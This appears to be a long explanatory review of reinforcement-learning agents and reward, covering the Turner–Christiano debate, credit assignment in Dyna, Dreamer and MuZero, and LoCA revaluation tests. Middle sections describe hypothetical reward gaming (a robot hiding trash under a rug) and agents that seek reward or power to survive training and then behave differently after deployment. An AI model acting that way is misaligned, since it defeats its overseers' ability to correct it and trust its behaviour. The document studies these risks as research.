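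Convergence can also take too long to matter. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs a problem with at most three actions in each state. Even with exact gradients and an equal chance of starting in any state, the number of updates the learner needs grows at least exponentially with how far ahead it values rewards. The problem was designed as a worst case for plain policy gradients, and natural policy gradients, a variant related to PPO, converge much faster in theory. Slow convergence therefore supports Turner's position less strongly than the lack of exploration does.

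If exploration is incomplete, the proof that training must end in a policy that gets the most reward no longer applies, but that doesn't show what a policy will pursue when training stops early. The theorem also assumes that every state has its own parameters, so it can't be used to predict how a neural network will generalise to a button it has never pressed.

### When the task and the reward come apart

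Christiano's main objection, made in a comment on the post, is that over time he expects gradient descent to favour policies that choose the actions they expect to be rewarded. Developers use gradient descent to find policies that get a lot of reward, and a policy that understands the world well will tend to get more reward this way than by trying to complete the task. His argument doesn't depend on convergence.

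This requires some difference between completing the task and getting reward, and Christiano thinks there will be one unless developers take extraordinary care. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy support him in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, arguing that reward functions are rarely perfect, partly because people reward what they believe will lead to their goals as well as the goals themselves. Human evaluators also make mistakes, so an AI that reasons about what they will approve of can often score slightly higher than one that reasons only about the task.

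Turner answered that this may be a good argument for why gradient descent should favour such a policy, but it doesn't explain how training would produce one. A learner improves only through what it actually does, so if it never acts on predicted reward, the higher score it would get by doing so remains hypothetical. Christiano had pointed out that GPT-3, an early large language model, learned to use the meanings of words despite starting without that ability. Turner replied that training on text differs from reinforcement learning because it provides an exact gradient towards the desired output.

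In the robot example, ordinary mistakes in the reward could produce a chain of causes. Suppose the robot sweeps trash under a rug and the person, seeing a clean floor, presses the button. T is 0 and R is 1, so the update raises w_R and leaves w_T unchanged. Starting from w_T = 3 and w_R = 2, about 140 such trials in a row would make the weights equal, and further trials would make the robot favour reward over the task. Turner's answer works well for the button, which the robot may never try, but less well for small errors that it will often come across by chance during training.

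Even then, the robot need not come to pursue reward itself. Whenever it was rewarded for hiding trash under the rug, the floor also looked clean to the person, so a feature that represented a clean-looking floor would have received the same credit as R. Errors in the reward weaken goals that match only the intended task, but they strengthen every goal that fits the errors as well as pursuing reward does.

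### What the training record leaves open

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025) generalise this point in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They consider a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. Some of the tests are wrong, so an agent that wants only to write correct code will miss some reward. Several other motivations can lead to the highest reward. The agent might want reward itself. It might want long-term power, and seek reward so that training preserves it and the developers deploy it. Or it might have several narrower aims, such as passing the tests, including the wrong ones, and pleasing the reward model. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), adds that agents with these different motivations could behave identically throughout training and very differently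 after deployment.

The training record is therefore not enough to tell them apart. As long as T and R agree on every trial, the robot's two weights rise by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at 1. If the robot had started with w_T = 0 and w_R = 1, the same trials and rewards would have made it prefer the button to the trash can. Training on cases where T and R differ would distinguish these two robots, but it would not distinguish a robot that pursues reward from one that pursues clean-looking floors.

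Something other than the rewards must determine which motivation develops, and Mallen and Shlegeris describe several possibilities. A language model's earlier training on human text may make some motivations more likely from the start. Gradient descent may also favour a single general aim over many narrow ones because a single aim takes fewer parameters to represent, or it may favour narrow habits because they take less computation to use.

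The variety of tasks matters too. Turner himself suggested that if an agent is trained both to solve mazes and to write sonnets, both tasks might strengthen its thoughts about reward, while only the mazes would strengthen its thoughts about mazes. Mallen and Shlegeris similarly argue that an agent that keeps meeting new kinds of task will do better with a general aim, such as getting reward, than with a separate habit for each task. But they add that developers might use only a few reward functions, in which case one narrow aim for each could be enough.

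Byrnes suggested weakening Turner's claim to say that a trained agent will not *necessarily* try to maximise reward. He thinks that after a few early successes in which reward and the task go together, an agent might come to want the task, the reward or both, and that it is hard to predict which. Christiano's objection does not refute this weaker claim. But Turner's prediction that reward will not be an agent's main motivation and Christiano's expectation that training will favour reward-seeking both need further evidence about how agents begin and what they explore.

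In the appendices to *Without specific countermeasures*, Ajeya Cotra described experiments that would make her less confident in arguments from selection. A researcher would first show that a trained model can recognise some property, such as the colour red. They would then choose a reward that seems to favour using this ability, such as a reward for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that the model would do something else, such as approach purple ones. Cotra said many such results across different domains would probably change her views a lot.

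## How do Dyna, Dreamer and MuZero assign credit through a learned model?

Turner's answer to Christiano relies on the fact that a model-free agent learns only from what it actually does. An agent with a world model can also learn from actions it has only simulated. Dyna, Dreamer and MuZero all learn a model that predicts reward, but they use its predictions at different points. This affects whether predicted reward influences the trained agent's choices.

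### Dyna: extra practice between real steps

Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, presented Dyna as a single process that works alternately on the real world and on a learned model of it. The version called Dyna-Q adds a model to Q-learning and repeats four steps:

1. The agent takes the action with the highest stored value, apart from occasional exploration.
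2. It updates that value from the real reward and the real next state, using the ordinary Q-learning rule.
3. It records in the model which state and reward followed the action.
4. It picks a state and action it has met before, uses the model to predict the next state and reward, and applies the same Q-learning rule to the simulated step. It does this *n* times before acting again.

The same learning rule applies to real and simulated steps. In the maze, suppose the agent's model already predicts a reward of 0 for cheese, but the stored value of turning left is still 1.0. Five simulated left turns lower that value to 0.59, as five real ones did for the model-free agent. This is below the 0.6 stored for turning right, so the agent turns right on its first real trip. If the agent simulates left and right turns equally often, it needs about ten simulated trips, because the right turns leave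 the value of turning right at 0.6.

Simulated practice doesn't help if the agent's model is too simple. The most basic Dyna-Q model is a table with one entry for each state-action pair, so eating bad cheese in a cage changes the entry for the cage but leaves the entry for the cheese room at 1.0.

Many model-free agents also train further by replaying stored real steps. Machado points out in the lecture slides *CMPUT 628 Deep RL* that this makes the advantage of a learned model harder to see. In the maze, however, replay would make matters worse, because every stored trip to the cheese ended with a reward of 1.0.

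Dyna's model represents reward explicitly, but Sutton's later summary, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, says that "no planning intervenes between perception and action". After its simulated practice, the agent turns right because 0.59 is less than 0.6, and cheese still plays no part in its choice. A psychologist who saw only the first real trip would call the behaviour goal-directed. A revaluation test therefore cannot distinguish an agent that plans at the junction from one that rehearsed beforehand and acts from stored values.

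### Dreamer: a policy that practises in imagination

Dyna-Q's table would be useless for an agent that sees through a camera, because the agent almost never receives exactly the same image twice. Dreamer compresses each image into a short code and predicts in terms of these codes. The third version, DreamerV3, appeared in 2023, and *Nature* published it in 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*.

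The world model's encoder turns the current image into a code, and its sequence model keeps a running memory of earlier codes and actions. The code and memory together form the model state. A dynamics predictor uses only the memory to predict the next code before the image arrives. Three other networks take the model state as input. The reward predictor outputs the reward, another network predicts whether the episode will continue, and a decoder is trained to reconstruct the image.

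Hafner and colleagues train all these parts on recorded experience to minimise a sum of three losses:

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep

The prediction loss, L_pred, measures errors in the reconstructed image, the reward and the end of the episode. L_dyn and L_rep both measure how far the predicted code is from the code the encoder produces from the image. L_dyn trains the dynamics predictor to predict the encoder's codes better, while L_rep trains the encoder to produce codes that are easier to predict. L_rep has a small weight because an encoder could make its codes perfectly predictable by leaving out all the useful information. For the same reason, both losses stop affecting training once the mismatch is small enough.

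Two more networks learn behaviour. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a value function. Training starts from a model state taken from recorded experience. The actor samples an action, the sequence model updates its memory, the dynamics predictor supplies the next code, and the reward predictor supplies a reward. Fifteen such steps make one imagined trajectory. Dreamer then works backwards along it and calculates a target return for each step:

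R_t = r_t + γ[(1 − λ)V(s_{t+1}) + λR_{t+1}]

Here r_t is the predicted reward, V is the critic's estimate, and λ (lambda) is 0.95. Apart from discounting, the target is the predicted reward plus a weighted average of the critic's estimate for the next state (5%) and the target already calculated for that state (95%). At the last imagined step, the critic's estimate replaces all later rewards. If the episode ends, the bracket is zero. The critic learns to predict these targets, and its estimate is also the baseline in the actor's REINFORCE updates.

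In the worthless cheese example, suppose the reward predictor already outputs 0 for eating the cheese, while the critic still values both the junction and the cheese room at 1.0. In an imagined rollout, the actor turns left and eats. With γ = 1, the target for eating is 0, and the target for turning left is 0.05 × 1.0 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05. This is 0.95 below the critic's estimate for the junction, so the update makes turning left less likely. One-step Q-learning would at first have used the outdated 1.0 as its target for the turn.

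During training, the actor is trained to maximise the predicted reward, even when the prediction is wrong. Hafner and colleagues found that a randomly initialised reward predictor and critic could initially predict large rewards that didn't exist, which delayed learning, so they initialised the output weights of both networks to zero. Real rewards affect the actor only indirectly, by training the reward predictor and helping to train the critic, which learns partly from recorded trajectories.

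The trained agent runs the encoder and the sequence model because the actor needs their output to choose an action. The agent no longer needs the reward predictor, the critic or any imagined trajectories.

DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings and did better than PPO in all eight groups of tasks. The best-known task was to find a diamond in the video game Minecraft, starting with nothing and without human play to copy. The agent had to gather materials and make tools, and received a reward of 1 for each of twelve milestones, such as making a wooden pickaxe. All ten agents that Hafner and colleagues trained found at least one diamond, but by the end of training they did so in only 0.4% of episodes.

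These agents imagined fifteen steps at a time, which at twenty actions a second is three quarters of a second. An experienced human player needs about twenty minutes to find a diamond, so the imagined trajectories were far too short to cover the whole route. The critic's estimates have to carry credit across any interval longer than those fifteen steps, as they would in a model-free agent. Imagination gives the actor far more practice and lets it try actions that the agent didn't take at that moment.

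### Dreamer 4: learning without touching the game

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) tested their next system, Dreamer 4, on a harder version of the diamond task, in which it had to learn from 2,541 hours of recorded human play without access to the game during training.

Training has three phases. In the first, a large neural network learns to predict the video from the players' mouse and keyboard actions. In the second, the network also receives a label for the current task, such as mining iron, and two small networks learn to predict the player's actions and the reward for completing the task. In the third, Hafner and colleagues freeze the large network and train the policy in generated video, using the reward predictor to score each step. A penalty discourages the policy from moving far from the human behaviour it first learned to imitate.

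Some design choices keep the simulated experience realistic. The part of the network that generates video doesn't receive the task label, so the task can influence the imagined future only through the agent's actions. Hafner and colleagues also trained the video predictions on an unfiltered sample of the recordings. If they had used the recordings they selected for success, the model would have generated overly optimistic futures, and the policy would have received credit for successes that its actions didn't cause.

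In 1,000 hour-long test games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90%, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. An agent that started from Google's Gemma 3 model and only imitated the recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Practice in imagination helped most with the hardest items and made the agent faster. But the engineers supplied the overall plan, a fixed sequence of task labels that guided Dreamer 4 through the intermediate steps during the test.

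In the cleaning robot example, the weight on predicted reward could grow only after the robot's network had started to compute that prediction. Dreamer 4 is relevant because its policy and reward predictor read the same internal vector, which training makes useful for predicting reward at the current step and the next eight. The policy could therefore come to depend on expected reward, even if the agent acts without running the reward predictor. It could just as well depend on features that represent iron ore or a furnace, which the vector probably also contains. Success rates cannot show which the policy uses.

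### MuZero: comparing predicted futures before every move

MuZero consults its reward predictions when it acts. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three functions, which they train together:

- The representation function turns recent observations into a hidden state, a list of numbers with no prescribed meaning.
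- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and outputs a policy and a value.

Before each move, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search made up of many short simulations. Each one starts from the current hidden state and follows actions through the part of the tree that earlier simulations have built. At every state it takes the action with the highest score:

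Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average return that earlier simulations predicted after taking this action, and P(s, a) is the probability that the policy network gives it. N(s) counts how many times the search has chosen any action in this state, N(s, a) counts only the times it has chosen this one, and c is about 1.25. The formula favours actions with high predicted returns and actions to which the policy network gives high probability, but the network's effect on an action's score shrinks as the search tries that action more often.

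When a simulation reaches an action that the search hasn't tried, the dynamics function predicts the reward and the next hidden state, and the prediction function estimates that state's value. MuZero adds up the discounted rewards along the path and the discounted value at the end, then uses the total to update Q for every action on the path.

In the maze, MuZero's search can override a habit. Suppose each trip is a single action with nothing after it, and ignore MuZero's rescaling of Q. The policy network gives turning left a probability of 85%, but the dynamics function already predicts a reward of 0 for left and 0.6 for right. If the first simulation goes left, so do the next four, because the policy network prefers left. The sixth goes right and finds the 0.6. After fifty simulations, the number MuZero used per search in Atari games, 39 have gone right and 11 left. Early in training,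 MuZero picks actions in proportion to these counts, so it would turn right 78% of the time without having made a new trip. Later in training, it favours the most visited action more strongly.

MuZero trains on recorded games. It starts from a recorded position, runs the dynamics function for five steps along the actions the agent really took, and compares its predictions at each step with three targets:

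| Prediction | Target |
|---|---|
| Reward | The reward the agent actually received |
| Value | The final result in board games; in Atari, the sum of the next several real rewards plus the search's value estimate after them |
| Policy | The proportion of simulations in which the search chose each action |

MuZero assigns credit quite differently from REINFORCE because its policy network learns from the search's comparison of actions. A move can therefore become more likely even though the agent didn't play it.

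MuZero played Go slightly better than AlphaZero, and it beat R2D2, then the best model-free agent for Atari, in 42 of 57 games. Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training method with Q-learning while keeping the network size and amount of training the same. On Ms. Pac-Man, this model-free version learned more slowly than the original and ended with a much lower score.

Like Dyna, a variant of MuZero used its learned model to learn more from old experience. It repeated the search on old recordings with the latest network, which produced new policy and value targets without any new play. With 200 million frames per game, this variant reached a median of 731% of the human score, compared with 431% for the best earlier agent given the same amount of experience.

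### A model that need not contain the cheese

MuZero has no decoder, and nothing in its training requires the hidden state to contain enough information to reconstruct the screen or the board. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) explains why such a model can still be good enough for planning. A Bellman update calculates a new value for a state by averaging the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state over everything that might happen:

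(T_π v)(s) = E_π[r + γv(s′)]

Here π is the policy the agent follows, v is any function that assigns values to states, and E_π is the average under that policy. A model is value equivalent to the real environment, for a given set of policies and value functions, if it produces the same Bellman updates as the environment for all of them, even if it is wrong about everything else. A follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), proved that a simplified version of MuZero's loss limits how far its model can be from a form of value equivalence.

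Suppose the maze had a third room, with bread that also gives a reward of 1.0. A value-equivalent model could use the same hidden state for the bread room and the cheese room, because every Bellman update would come out the same. An agent that planned with this model could not prefer cheese to bread. If the cheese alone became worthless, lowering the model's prediction for cheese would also lower it for bread, until further training separated the two rooms. Merging the rooms this way would raise Dreamer's reconstruction loss, because its decoder has to produce an image of cheese for one room and bread for the other.

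The kind of world model therefore affects what an agent can pursue. An agent that must predict its observations has to represent many of the outcomes around it, whether or not they matter for reward. MuZero can plan with little more than estimates of expected reward, but its training doesn't prevent it from representing outcomes such as cheese, which may well help it predict reward in new situations.

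DreamerV3 and MuZero also differ in what they learn from. In tests on fourteen tasks, Hafner and colleagues found that DreamerV3's performance depended mainly on learning to reconstruct its observations, and less on using reward and value predictions to shape its internal representation. MuZero relies entirely on predicting reward, value and policy.

### How far MuZero's model can be trusted

MuZero's training aims at value equivalence, but the trained model may fall short of it. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks, Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Lunar Lander, and 20 agents on the Atari game Breakout. They then fed sequences of actions into each agent's model and compared the total reward it predicted with the reward those actions earned in the real environment.

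The predictions were very accurate one or two steps ahead, but the errors grew with every further step, even when the actions came from the agent's own policy. Errors were also larger for action sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. This held in all three environments and grew stronger with training, perhaps because the agents' behaviour became less varied.

He and colleagues also used models saved early in training to evaluate the policies that the same agents learned later. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, the early models' evaluations of these better policies were inaccurate. This limits planning, because a search cannot find a better policy if the model scores that policy incorrectly. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where the test covered only five steps ahead.

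They then tested the model with a search that got no guidance from the policy network. They gave every action the same prior probability and replaced the value network's estimates with random play inside the model. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, this search failed completely. In Cart Pole it worked to some extent, but much less well than the same search with a perfect model. Restoring the policy network's guidance helped, partly because it kept the search close to familiar actions, for which the model's predictions were more accurate. But in Breakout, the guided search did no better than the policy network alone.

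However, when He and colleagues also let MuZero use its value network, search improved on the policy network throughout training in all three environments. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that search guided by a strong policy and value network worked as well with the learned model as with the real rules, even when it ran a hundred times longer than in training. He and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to systems that train their models differently.

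MuZero's planning therefore depends more on its habits than the search formula suggests. The agent compares predicted rewards every time it acts, but mostly for courses of action its policy already favours, and its predictions about unfamiliar ones are unreliable. To predict accurately the reward from a reward button it had never pressed, it would need a model that generalises much better than the models in these experiments did.

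### Language models that practise on predicted outcomes

Researchers have started to apply the same methods to language-model agents, which browse websites or write code by producing text. For such an agent, a state might be the text of a web page, an action might be a click, and the world model predicts the next page. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) describes several Dyna-style methods that train a language model to predict what follows an action, and others that use simulated web pages to plan or to generate training data.

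*Imagine-then-Plan* (2026) uses its world model when the agent acts. The agent first learns from expert demonstrations, then collects its own experience, and a second language model learns from both to predict the next state. Before acting, the agent reads an imagined continuation of its current situation and adjusts how far ahead to look. The world model predicts states and has no separate reward output, so any evaluation of the imagined future has to come from the agent's own network.

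*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to predict the results of its actions. The model reasons in words about what an action will do, then predicts the next state. A separate network measures how close the prediction is in meaning to the actual next state, and the reward depends on this similarity. The model is trained on rewards for completing tasks only afterwards. By the same reasoning as for the cleaning robot, this order could matter, because an agent that already predicts the consequences of its actions can assign credit to features of the outcome from its first success.

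The closest parallel to Dreamer's use of predicted reward comes from attempts to automate AI research, where testing a proposal means running an experiment. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a method called WMRL, in which a frozen language model predicts the result of each proposed experiment and the prediction serves as the reward. At every training step, WMRL rescales these predictions to fit a set of real results. Rescaling never changes their order, so if the frozen model ranks a bad proposal above a good one, training will favour the bad one. The paper's own method instead runs a few of the top-rated proposals and adds the results to the records from which its frozen model makes predictions, which gives the model a chance to correct its ranking.

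Both of these methods keep the predictor separate from the policy. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), in a version updated to cover Dreamer 4, compares that system's training with that of language models, since both learn from a large body of human data and then improve by reinforcement learning on generated experience, but notes that in an ordinary language model the policy and the world model are the same network. With Dyna, Dreamer or MuZero, an engineer can identify the component that predicts reward and check whether the agent runs it when it acts. A language model's design doesn't reveal whether a prediction of reward influences what it writes, so researchers have to study its behaviour or its internal activity.

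## Do model-based agents change course when rewards change?

A revaluation test, like the one with the worthless cheese, can provide behavioural evidence of what a system's choices depend on when its design doesn't reveal this. In *The LoCA Regret*, Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) designed such a test for artificial agents, the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test. It is meant to measure how well an agent uses a world model. Learning speed on a single task is a poor measure of this, because an agent can also learn quickly by exploring or generalising well.

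### How the LoCA test works

The environment has two end points, T1 and T2, far apart. Reaching T2 always gives a reward of 2. Reaching T1 gives 4 at first and 1 later, and nothing else gives any reward. A one-way boundary surrounds T1, so an agent inside it cannot get out. The test has three phases:

1. The agent trains from starting points all over the environment while T1 gives 4, and learns to head for T1 from almost everywhere.
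2. The experimenters lower the reward at T1 to 1 and start every episode inside the boundary. The agent experiences the new reward many times but sees nothing of the rest of the environment.
3. The agent trains everywhere again. At regular intervals, the experimenters pause its learning, start it about halfway between T1 and T2, and record how often it reaches T2.

An agent that plans well with an accurate model should head for T2 at the first check. It learned the way to T2 in phase 1 and the new reward at T1 in phase 2. Because it starts halfway between the two, it only has to compare a reward of 1 at T1 with a reward of 2 at T2. A model-free agent should head for T1, because it never crosses the boundary from outside during phase 2, so its stored values for states outside still reflect T1's old reward of 4.

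The score is the LoCA regret:

regret = Σ (1 − f_i) · Δ

Here f_i is the fraction of test episodes that reach T2 at check i, and Δ is the number of training steps between checks. An agent that succeeds from the start has a regret of 0, while one that always fails for 2,000 training steps and then always succeeds has a regret of about 2,000.

Van Seijen and colleagues first tried the test on a small grid, where they could build a nearly ideal planner:

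| Agent | LoCA regret |
|---|---|
| Planner that recalculates every state's value from its model | 0 |
| Agent with the same kind of model that updates only the current state's value | 1,720 |
| Sarsa, a model-free method that spreads credit over many earlier steps | 14,920 |
| Q-learning | 39,520 |

The planner still scored 0 when it learned ten times more slowly or when irrelevant information made its world five times larger. The test therefore measures how well an agent uses what it has learned, and doesn't penalise slow learning.

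The kind of model also matters. An agent whose model predicted five steps ahead in one jump had a regret of 34,770, almost as high as Q-learning's. The agent's position five steps after an action also depends on its next four choices. During training, an agent that stepped towards T2 usually turned round and went back towards T1, so the model predicts that it will do so again.

### MuZero adapts, but not immediately

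Van Seijen and colleagues then tested MuZero on Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill. They put T1 at the top of the hill and T2 at the bottom, where the car had to be almost stationary. MuZero's regret ranged from 2,240 to 6,120, depending on its settings, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa.

MuZero must have used something it had learned before the change to get its best result, not just learned faster. When both agents learned the changed task from scratch, the same version of MuZero had a regret of 15,210, higher than Sarsa's 12,550. But MuZero plans before every move, so one might have expected it to score 0.

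The length of the task helps explain why MuZero didn't adapt. T1 and T2 were 80 to 120 steps from the starting points. MuZero ran 50 simulations before each move, and each simulation adds one state to the search tree, so the search could look at most 50 steps ahead and had to rely on the value network beyond that. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that MuZero trains its value network partly on value estimates that it stored with its old recordings. While the agent trains only near T1, the stored estimates for the rest of the environment don't change. The variant of MuZero that repeats its search on old recordings would update these estimates, so it might adapt better.

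### PlaNet and DreamerV2 fail with old data and without it

Wan and colleagues also criticised how the original test measured adaptation. In its last phase the agent trains everywhere, so even a model-free agent improves. They therefore tested each agent during the phase when it trained only near T1, and called it adaptive if it got close to the best possible return from starting points across the whole environment.

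They tested DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, and PlaNet, an earlier system from the same line of research. PlaNet has no policy network or value function, so it has no habits if habit means acting from a stored policy or stored values. Before each action, it generates many possible action sequences, adds up the rewards its model predicts for each, and refines the best ones.

Both agents learned from camera images to control a jointed arm with two targets in opposite corners. They earned reward for every time step the tip of the arm spent on a target. After the reward at one target, T1, fell, neither agent adapted, even though DreamerV2 trained near T1 for another 500,000 steps.

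Wan and colleagues traced the failures to the replay buffer, the store of past experience from which both agents train their world models. They ran each agent in two ways:

- When they left the buffer alone, it still contained many visits to T1 from before the change, and the model went on predicting too much reward there. Under these conditions, neither agent reached 80% of the best possible return even in the last phase, when it trained everywhere again, and this was true of every setting they tried.
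- When they emptied the buffer at the change, the model learned the new reward at T1 but lost its knowledge of the rewards everywhere else. The new data came only from the area around T1, and training a neural network on one area can overwrite what it has learned about others. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

An agent that plans perfectly can still choose badly if its reward predictor learns from old data. A predictor that minimises squared error will predict the average of the rewards in its data. Suppose T1 used to give 4 and now gives 1, while T2 gives 2. If half of the stored visits to T1 are old and half are new, the predicted reward for T1 is 2.5, so the agent would still choose it. The agent will switch to T2 only when more than two thirds of the stored visits to T1 are new.

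Neural networks make this problem much harder. Wan and colleagues modified a version of Dyna that uses a simpler kind of model, in which learning about one state affects predictions for only a few others. The modified version adapted quickly and came close to the best possible return, but it failed when they replaced its model and value function with neural networks.

### Repairs, and tests of newer agents

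*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to discard old data about T1 and keep old data about everywhere else. When the agent stores a new experience and already has enough from similar states, it deletes the oldest of those. The agent judges similarity with a small network trained to give similar codes to states one action apart.

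With this change, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a version of Dyna-Q with neural networks all adapted. In DreamerV2, the predicted reward at T1 fell to about 1. With an ordinary large buffer, it stayed at about 2.5, which is what a predictor would give after seeing equal numbers of old and new visits. With a small buffer, DreamerV2 predicted the reward at T1 correctly but forgot the reward at T2.

DreamerV2 therefore failed because of its training data. Its method of learning behaviour in imagination was good enough for this task, but the agents needed only about 25 actions to reach a target, and Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues warn that longer tasks might also require better planning. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2025) instead uses separate models for different parts of the environment, so that learning about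 one part doesn't damage predictions about another. With this change, Deep Dyna-Q, PlaNet and Dreamer also adapted.

Researchers do not appear to have published LoCA results for DreamerV3 or Dreamer 4. Recent work mostly tests how agents adapt to changes in how the environment behaves, rather than changes in rewards. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), for example, reports that an agent with a world model needed about 10,000 steps to adjust to a change in how a physical model car handled, and suggests reward changes as a topic for future research.

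Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, found that old data can still slow DreamerV3's adaptation. Yang trained the agent to make a simulated robot walk, reaching a return of about 900, and then doubled gravity. Between 30,000 and 90,000 frames after the change, the agent's return averaged only 256 with its full replay buffer, compared with 459 when Yang discarded all but the most recent experience. After a smaller increase in gravity, the agent with the full buffer recovered almost completely, and discarding data made the result worse. The experiments covered one task with three runs per condition. Gravity changed everywhere at once, so the experiments didn't test whether the agent could apply what it learned in one place to others.

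DreamerV3 can also behave badly even when its reward predictor is accurate. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, trained it on four small grid tasks in sequence and kept all its past experience for replay. By the end of training, its average return on the second task was between 0.25 and 0.51, depending on the run, although it had scored at least 0.6 before moving on. Its reward predictor distinguished successful steps in that task from unrewarded ones as well as it had before.

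Nijjer then froze the world model and tried to restore the skill using only imagined experience. Dreamer's usual reinforcement learning update failed in all three runs, but training the actor to imitate the best quarter of its own imagined trajectories worked in all three. The tasks were small and their rewards never changed, but the result matters for revaluation tests because an agent of this kind could predict a new reward correctly and still not act on it.

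### Successor features: adapting to new values without planning

An agent can also change course without simulating the future step by step. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a method that separates what will happen from how much it is worth. The method builds on an idea that Peter Dayan published in 1993.

The method describes each step by a list of features, φ (phi), and gives each feature a reward weight. The reward is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights:

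r(s, a) = φ(s, a) · w

The successor features, ψ (psi), are the total future features the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy π, with later features discounted. Multiplying them by the same weights gives the value of the action:

Q^π(s, a) = ψ^π(s, a) · w

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Successor Features for Navigation across Similar Environments* (2016) explains that the agent can learn ψ from real steps with a temporal-difference rule that uses features in place of rewards. The agent doesn't need a model that predicts the next state.

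In the cheese maze, let the two features be eating cheese and drinking water, with weights of 1.0 and 0.6. After training, ψ is (1, 0) for turning left and (0, 1) for turning right.

| Situation | Stored value of left | Stored value of right | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training | 1 × 1.0 + 0 × 0.6 = 1.0 | 0 × 1.0 + 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 | Left, to the cheese |
| Cheese becomes worthless | 1 × 0 + 0 × 0.6 = 0 | 0 × 0 + 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 | Right, to the water |
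| Cheese regains its value, and the rooms swap contents | 1.0 | 0.6 | Left, to the water |

Once the weight for cheese is 0, the agent turns right on its first trip, just as a planner would. After the swap, it mistakenly turns left when a planner would turn right, because its successor features still associate turning left with cheese. With a learning rate of 0.1, one more left turn changes ψ for left from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.1) and lowers the value from 1.0 to 0.96. Further left turns bring the value closer to 0.6 but never below it. An agent that always chose the higher value would never discover that the cheese was now on the right.

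Changing the reward weights isn't always enough, either. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) defines successor features under a given policy, so they describe what will happen if the agent keeps following that policy. Suppose an agent in the LoCA test stands 12 steps from both T1 and T2 and has stored successor features only for its old policy, which heads for T1. With a discount factor of 0.97 and T1's new reward of 1, it values a step towards T1 at 0.97¹¹ ≈ 0.72. It values a step towards T2 at only 0.97¹³ ≈ 0.67, because it expects to turn round and go to T1. Going all the way to T2 is worth 2 × 0.97¹¹ ≈ 1.43. The agent fails the test even though it knows the new reward, for much the same reason as the agent whose model predicted five steps at once.

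### What passing or failing shows about motivation

If an agent passes a revaluation test, its behavior depends on what outcomes are currently worth, but it doesn't have to consider those outcomes when it acts. Dyna-Q with the repaired buffer passes the LoCA test by rehearsing beforehand, and an agent with successor features passes the simpler cheese test by multiplying two lists of numbers.

Passing the LoCA test doesn't show that the agent wants reward, either, because the agent can get reward only by reaching T1 or T2. The agent also keeps training after the reward changes, so it might pass because the new rewards changed its goals, in the way that people can come to dislike a food without caring about reward as such. To find out what the agent already pursued, an experimenter would have to tell it about the change without training it further, which is possible with language models. *When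 Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes a devaluation test for a language-model agent in which the experimenter either sets an outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase or tells the agent that the outcome is now worthless. It cautions that such simple tasks can be solved in many ways. For instance, an agent told that an outcome is worthless might treat the statement as an instruction to stop.

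A low score after rewards change doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is acting from habit. A model-free agent fails because it acts on outdated stored values, which is the closest match to habit. PlaNet compared predicted outcomes before every action but failed because its model predicted the wrong rewards. Wan and colleagues also found that two simple model-based agents earned less than Sarsa after the change. These agents mostly moved back and forth without reaching either end point, while Sarsa kept collecting the reduced reward at T1.

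An agent might also fail this test because it pursues T1 for its own sake. The experimenters changed only the reward that followed reaching T1, so an agent that had come to want to reach T1, as Turner's trash-collecting AI wants trash put away, could know about the lower reward and still go there. It would appear to act from habit, but it would find another way to T1 if someone blocked its usual route.

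An experimenter can separate some of these explanations by inspecting the reward predictor. If it still predicts a higher reward for T1 than for T2, the agent may be planning competently with bad information. If its predictions are correct and the agent goes to T1 anyway, the cause could be poor planning, an outdated policy or a lasting preference for T1. Blocking the route would help to tell these apart.

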